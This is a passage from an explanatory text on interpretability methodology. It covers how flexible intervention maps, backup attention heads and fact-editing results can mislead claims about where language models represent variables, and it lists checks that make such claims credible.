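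In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that if the function can be any invertible map, then under their assumptions every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task, so passing gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer. The first means that the input can be recovered from the activation, so the map can compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. The second ensures that after a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to the required answer. The map can therefore perform all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

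The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia language models on the same name task, with an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, randomly initialised models, which can't do the task, gave the algorithm's answer after 100% of swaps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

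Flexible maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons much more easily in the first two layers than in the third. Nonlinear maps worked nearly perfectly in all three layers, so the results no longer suggested that the comparisons were located mainly in the first two.

The objection to unrestricted probes also applies here. A sufficiently flexible probe can compute a variable from any activation that identifies the input, and a sufficiently flexible map can do the same and then steer the output. Researchers therefore need to limit what a map used for intervention can compute, just as they need to limit a probe used for prediction.

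Testing on new inputs is a partial safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that a map that scored well on new sentences with familiar names had low accuracy on names absent from its training. In the same way, a probe can score well on new sentences about the same seven days even if the arrangement of those days is arbitrary.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes the subspace account, which the experiment might be meant to test. Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps follow the model's own learning more closely, which makes linear representation seem plausible, but they can't formally justify that inference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds evidence that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the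 proposed variable. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk of such imitation grew with more flexible maps, but pure rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to use a variable in nonlinear form, although small recurrent networks do, as with the onion representations. Most searches allow only linear maps, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

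### Backup components

The misleading direction makes an uninvolved component look important, but backup components can hide the importance of one that is involved. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that when researchers ablate part of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over its role. Wang and colleagues had already found such backup heads in GPT-2 on the name task.

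Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, while head B adds nothing when A is intact but adds 2.5 when A's signal is missing. Ablating A lowers the difference by only 0.5, so A seems to matter little even though it contributed 3 in the original run. Holding B at its original activation during the ablation would reveal the full drop of 3.

B's contribution exists only because of the ablation, so recording the original run more carefully would not reveal it, unlike a second stored copy of a variable, which would already be present in that run.

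### Where a fact is and where an edit works

A successful edit might seem to confirm that researchers have found where a model stores something. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in the MLP layers of GPT models. They then changed individual facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, by editing the output matrix of one MLP. The edit makes the layer add an extra vector:

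extra output = (b · activation) × a

where b is a direction that recognises the subject and a pushes the model towards the new answer.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which is used to locate facts in a model, did not predict which layers were best to edit when changing a fact. Edits also succeeded in layers where the fact was apparently not stored.

Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. They approximated Meng and colleagues' edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction of the MLP's hidden activations. The two had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the intervention lost almost all its ability to insert the new fact. An edit can therefore detect the subject from information that the layer carries but doesn't use, and create a new route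 to the new answer without overwriting anything.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact at the edited location, because the edit may work by creating a new route. The new route isn't a defect, since editing is meant to change the model. The new-route explanation also doesn't determine where the model stores the fact, or whether causal tracing found the right place.

The same study found single directions that swapped one fact for another, and these also lost their effect without the ignored part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so it could have learned to return the other prompt's answer. This objection applies to the swaps but not to the comparison with Meng and colleagues' edits.

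### Checks that make a location credible

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates two claims that patching studies often combine. A network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention, but this agreement may not determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A claim about location also requires each variable to have its own block of coordinates, and changing that block must have the same effect as changing the variable.

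Good evidence beyond the effects of patching supports the residual-stream direction for name order in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues trained the direction on one set of names and sentence templates and tested it on another. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction to which the attention of the name-copying heads, which use the signal, is most sensitive. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random directions in that space. Activations along both directions clearly separated the two name orders, and the heads known to produce the signal wrote to the trained direction.

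Several further checks target the errors described above:

- Run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds there too, the search method may be supplying the computation.
- Patch the whole component as well as the chosen subspace. If only the subspace patch works, look for a silent pathway or for contributions that normally cancel.
- Hold out values of the variable, not just sentences, so that the search can't memorise the answer for each value.
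- Compare patched activations with natural ones, check whether the patch switches on units that are normally silent, and repeat the test in varied contexts.
- When an ablation has little effect, repeat it with later components held at their original activations.
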